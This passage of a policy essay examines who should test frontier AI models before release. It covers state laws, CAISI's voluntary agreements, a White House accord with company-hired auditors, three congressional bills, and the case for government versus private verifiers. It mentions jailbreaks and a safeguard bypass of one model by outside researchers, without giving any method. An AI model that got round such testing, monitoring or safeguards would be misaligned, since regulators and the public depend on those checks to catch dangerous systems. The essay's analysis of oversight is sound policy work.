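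The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the bill's drafters modelled it on the other two laws, with encouragement from industry lobbyists. Companies generally prefer one set of rules to fifty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus is modest, because a framework describes a company's plans for testing, and someone still has to check whether the tests are any good.

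### What Washington asks for

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gaining access to their major new models before and after release. CAISI can warn a developer, but the agreements give it no power to stop a launch. The public often learns of its findings from the developer, as happened with Fable's safeguards.

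On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Developers can legally decline, but doing so became harder ten days later, when the administration used export rules to force Fable 5 offline.

OpenAI complied when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners at first. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, cites both and concludes that government approval has become an established practice.

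*Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, calls this informal system "ad hoc governance" and argues for mandatory vetting. Companies can't know in advance what they will have to show, and the public has no way to find out what they showed. A company on bad terms with the administration also has no rule to cite.

### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

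The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

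As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies gave themselves only four weeks to find auditors, whereas METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company. A developer could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December with a firm that has never tested a language model. None of the five commitments covers what happens if an auditor finds something dangerous, or whether anyone outside the company can read the audit.

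The accord sets no penalty, but a company that breaks a public promise may still face legal action. For example, a developer that advertised an audit it never carried out would risk the kind of lawsuit that eight state attorneys general have brought against OpenAI.

| Rule or agreement | Status | Who tests | Who checks | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The developer | European Commission | Fine, restriction or withdrawal |
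| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The developer and independent evaluators | European Commission | The developer must prove compliance with the Act in another way |
| California's SB 53 | Law | The developer, by its own framework | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | The developer, by its own framework | State officials | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
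| CAISI agreements and June order | Voluntary | The government | The government | No set penalty |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An internal team and a hired auditor | The company's board | No set penalty |

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI in front of them by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them for the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in who does the testing:

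| Bill | Sponsor | Who tests | What a release needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No federal safety standard, but the government can block it |

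The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company's own staff could use it and before the public could. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain new abilities. It could require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated research. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties by acting in unintended ways. If that rule had applied in July, Hugging Face would have had a much simpler claim against OpenAI.

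The sponsors released an outline of the bill in November and a discussion draft in December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, regular testing would start around July 2028. Until then, the commerce secretary could halt models but would have to rely on voluntary tests to identify the dangerous ones.

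Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect turn the administration's informal approvals into a licensing system. One improvement would be that licence applicants can usually ask what the requirements are. In September, Schiff praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). A release licence alone would not have covered OpenAI's research model, so the monitors may matter more.

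The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It grew out of a draft published in June by Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The July version's override had no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. It also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model.

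The revised bill addresses much of this. Like the other two, it leaves stronger state laws in place, and it gives the government power to block a model. It still needs verifiers who mostly don't exist yet. It may also have lost Republican votes, since Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

These bills address disasters. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A single death would not qualify, so families like the Raines would still depend on the courts.

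A Senate draft in September would have imposed a legal duty of care on developers and let the federal government block models, but it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days after that report, a coalition organised around Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment, and urging them not to trade strong state laws for weak federal ones. By December, none of the three bills would do so.

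None of them is likely to become law in its present form, though. Unpassed bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### Who should do the testing?

Company testers know the model best and can start testing it during training. But few people still argue that their findings alone should be enough, and OpenAI itself called for mandatory evaluation in September 2026.

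Some critics suspect that companies ask for regulation in order to shape it. A large developer can afford a licence that would ruin a smaller rival, and can lobby for rules that hardly affect its own plans. In October, Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it arguably made dangerous releases legally harder to prevent than they already were. Companies may sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits them, so it matters who sets the standard, who chooses the tester and who sees the results.

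Supporters of private verifiers say these verifiers can adapt faster than a government agency. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, argued for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world outcomes. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compared the verifiers' work under the June draft to crash-testing cars. CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk, and the verifiers would report to it at least twice a year.

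Competition can also make testers lenient, because a developer that chooses its own tester has a reason to choose a lenient one. Pollution audits provide good evidence of this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory picked and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

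Congress could easily copy the changes made in Gujarat by having a regulator assign the verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. The changes might achieve less in AI, because a jailbreak is harder to measure than smoke. The White House accord looks more like the system that failed in Gujarat, because each company hires its own auditor.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private verifiers are necessary, and criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation for assuming a new industry of them. It argues that government testers could be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five leading developers to examine. AISI's quick progress against Fable 5's safeguards suggests that a government can hire skilled testers.

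Money is a bigger obstacle. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers this too little to assess models systematically. METR's computing at OpenAI would have cost about $400,000, so the entire budget would pay for the computing in about 37 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to pass government tests is only as strong as the agency's ability to carry them out. An agency without enough staff has to either approve models it has barely examined or delay their release.

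Independence is also difficult in a field this small. *Trust but Verify* notes that since working on it, one writer has joined the California office that receives companies' safety reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Nobody did anything wrong by changing jobs, but a government tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, just as METR has a reason to stay on good terms with developers that might invite it back.

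Developers worry about delay, because 30 days is a long time for a company that replaces its best model within weeks. A 30-day test need not add 30 days to the schedule if testers start on an unfinished model, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the developer may still change the model during testing, as OpenAI did then, and this problem is harder to solve. If every late change restarted the 30 days, developers would avoid fixing flaws near the end. Without any retesting, the public could receive a different model from the one the government approved. A workable rule would say which changes need a new test, and perhaps require the developer to repeat only the tests that the change could affect.

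The most serious objection to government testers is that officials could misuse their power for political ends. An official who can block a dangerous model can also punish a company that has annoyed the president, or approve a friend's model without looking closely. The order against Fable 5 made this fear more concrete, especially after the report that officials had disliked the politics of Anthropic's reviewer. Private verifiers reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the government still decides who can be a verifier.

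The usual protections are published standards, written reasons and an appeal to a court. Jacobs' office promises "due process" in the SAFE AI Act. Under the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, an attorney general would have had to go to court over a model that a verifier considered too dangerous. Requiring a court case makes abuse harder, but a court may be too slow if a model is already helping people break into hospitals. An emergency order that lapses after a couple of weeks unless a judge renews it would limit both abuse and delay fairly well.

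### Outside researchers

Most of these rules are about testers whom a company or government has chosen. People who test through an ordinary account get much less from them.

The EU's Code of Practice offers independent evaluators the most protection. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against them, by legal or technical means, for their tests or for publishing what they find. Technical retaliation should include closing an evaluator's account. The evaluators must protect users' data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. Anthropic signed the Code, so these evaluators get a limit on publication delays that its bug-bounty policy doesn't give anyone else.

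However, the promise is meant for evaluators whom the company has given access for this purpose. A student who finds a jailbreak at home may not be covered, and would have to persuade the company to extend the promise to her.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but not outsiders. None of the companies' five commitments under the White House accord mentions outside researchers. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act lists safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties and an emergency power, but no safe harbour.

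Official testing could even hinder these researchers if developers with a government certificate felt free to dismiss anyone without one. Yet official testers had examined Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers found their bypass. Congress could protect such researchers from lawsuits by adding a clause to any of the three bills, and the clause wouldn't require a larger budget for CAISI.
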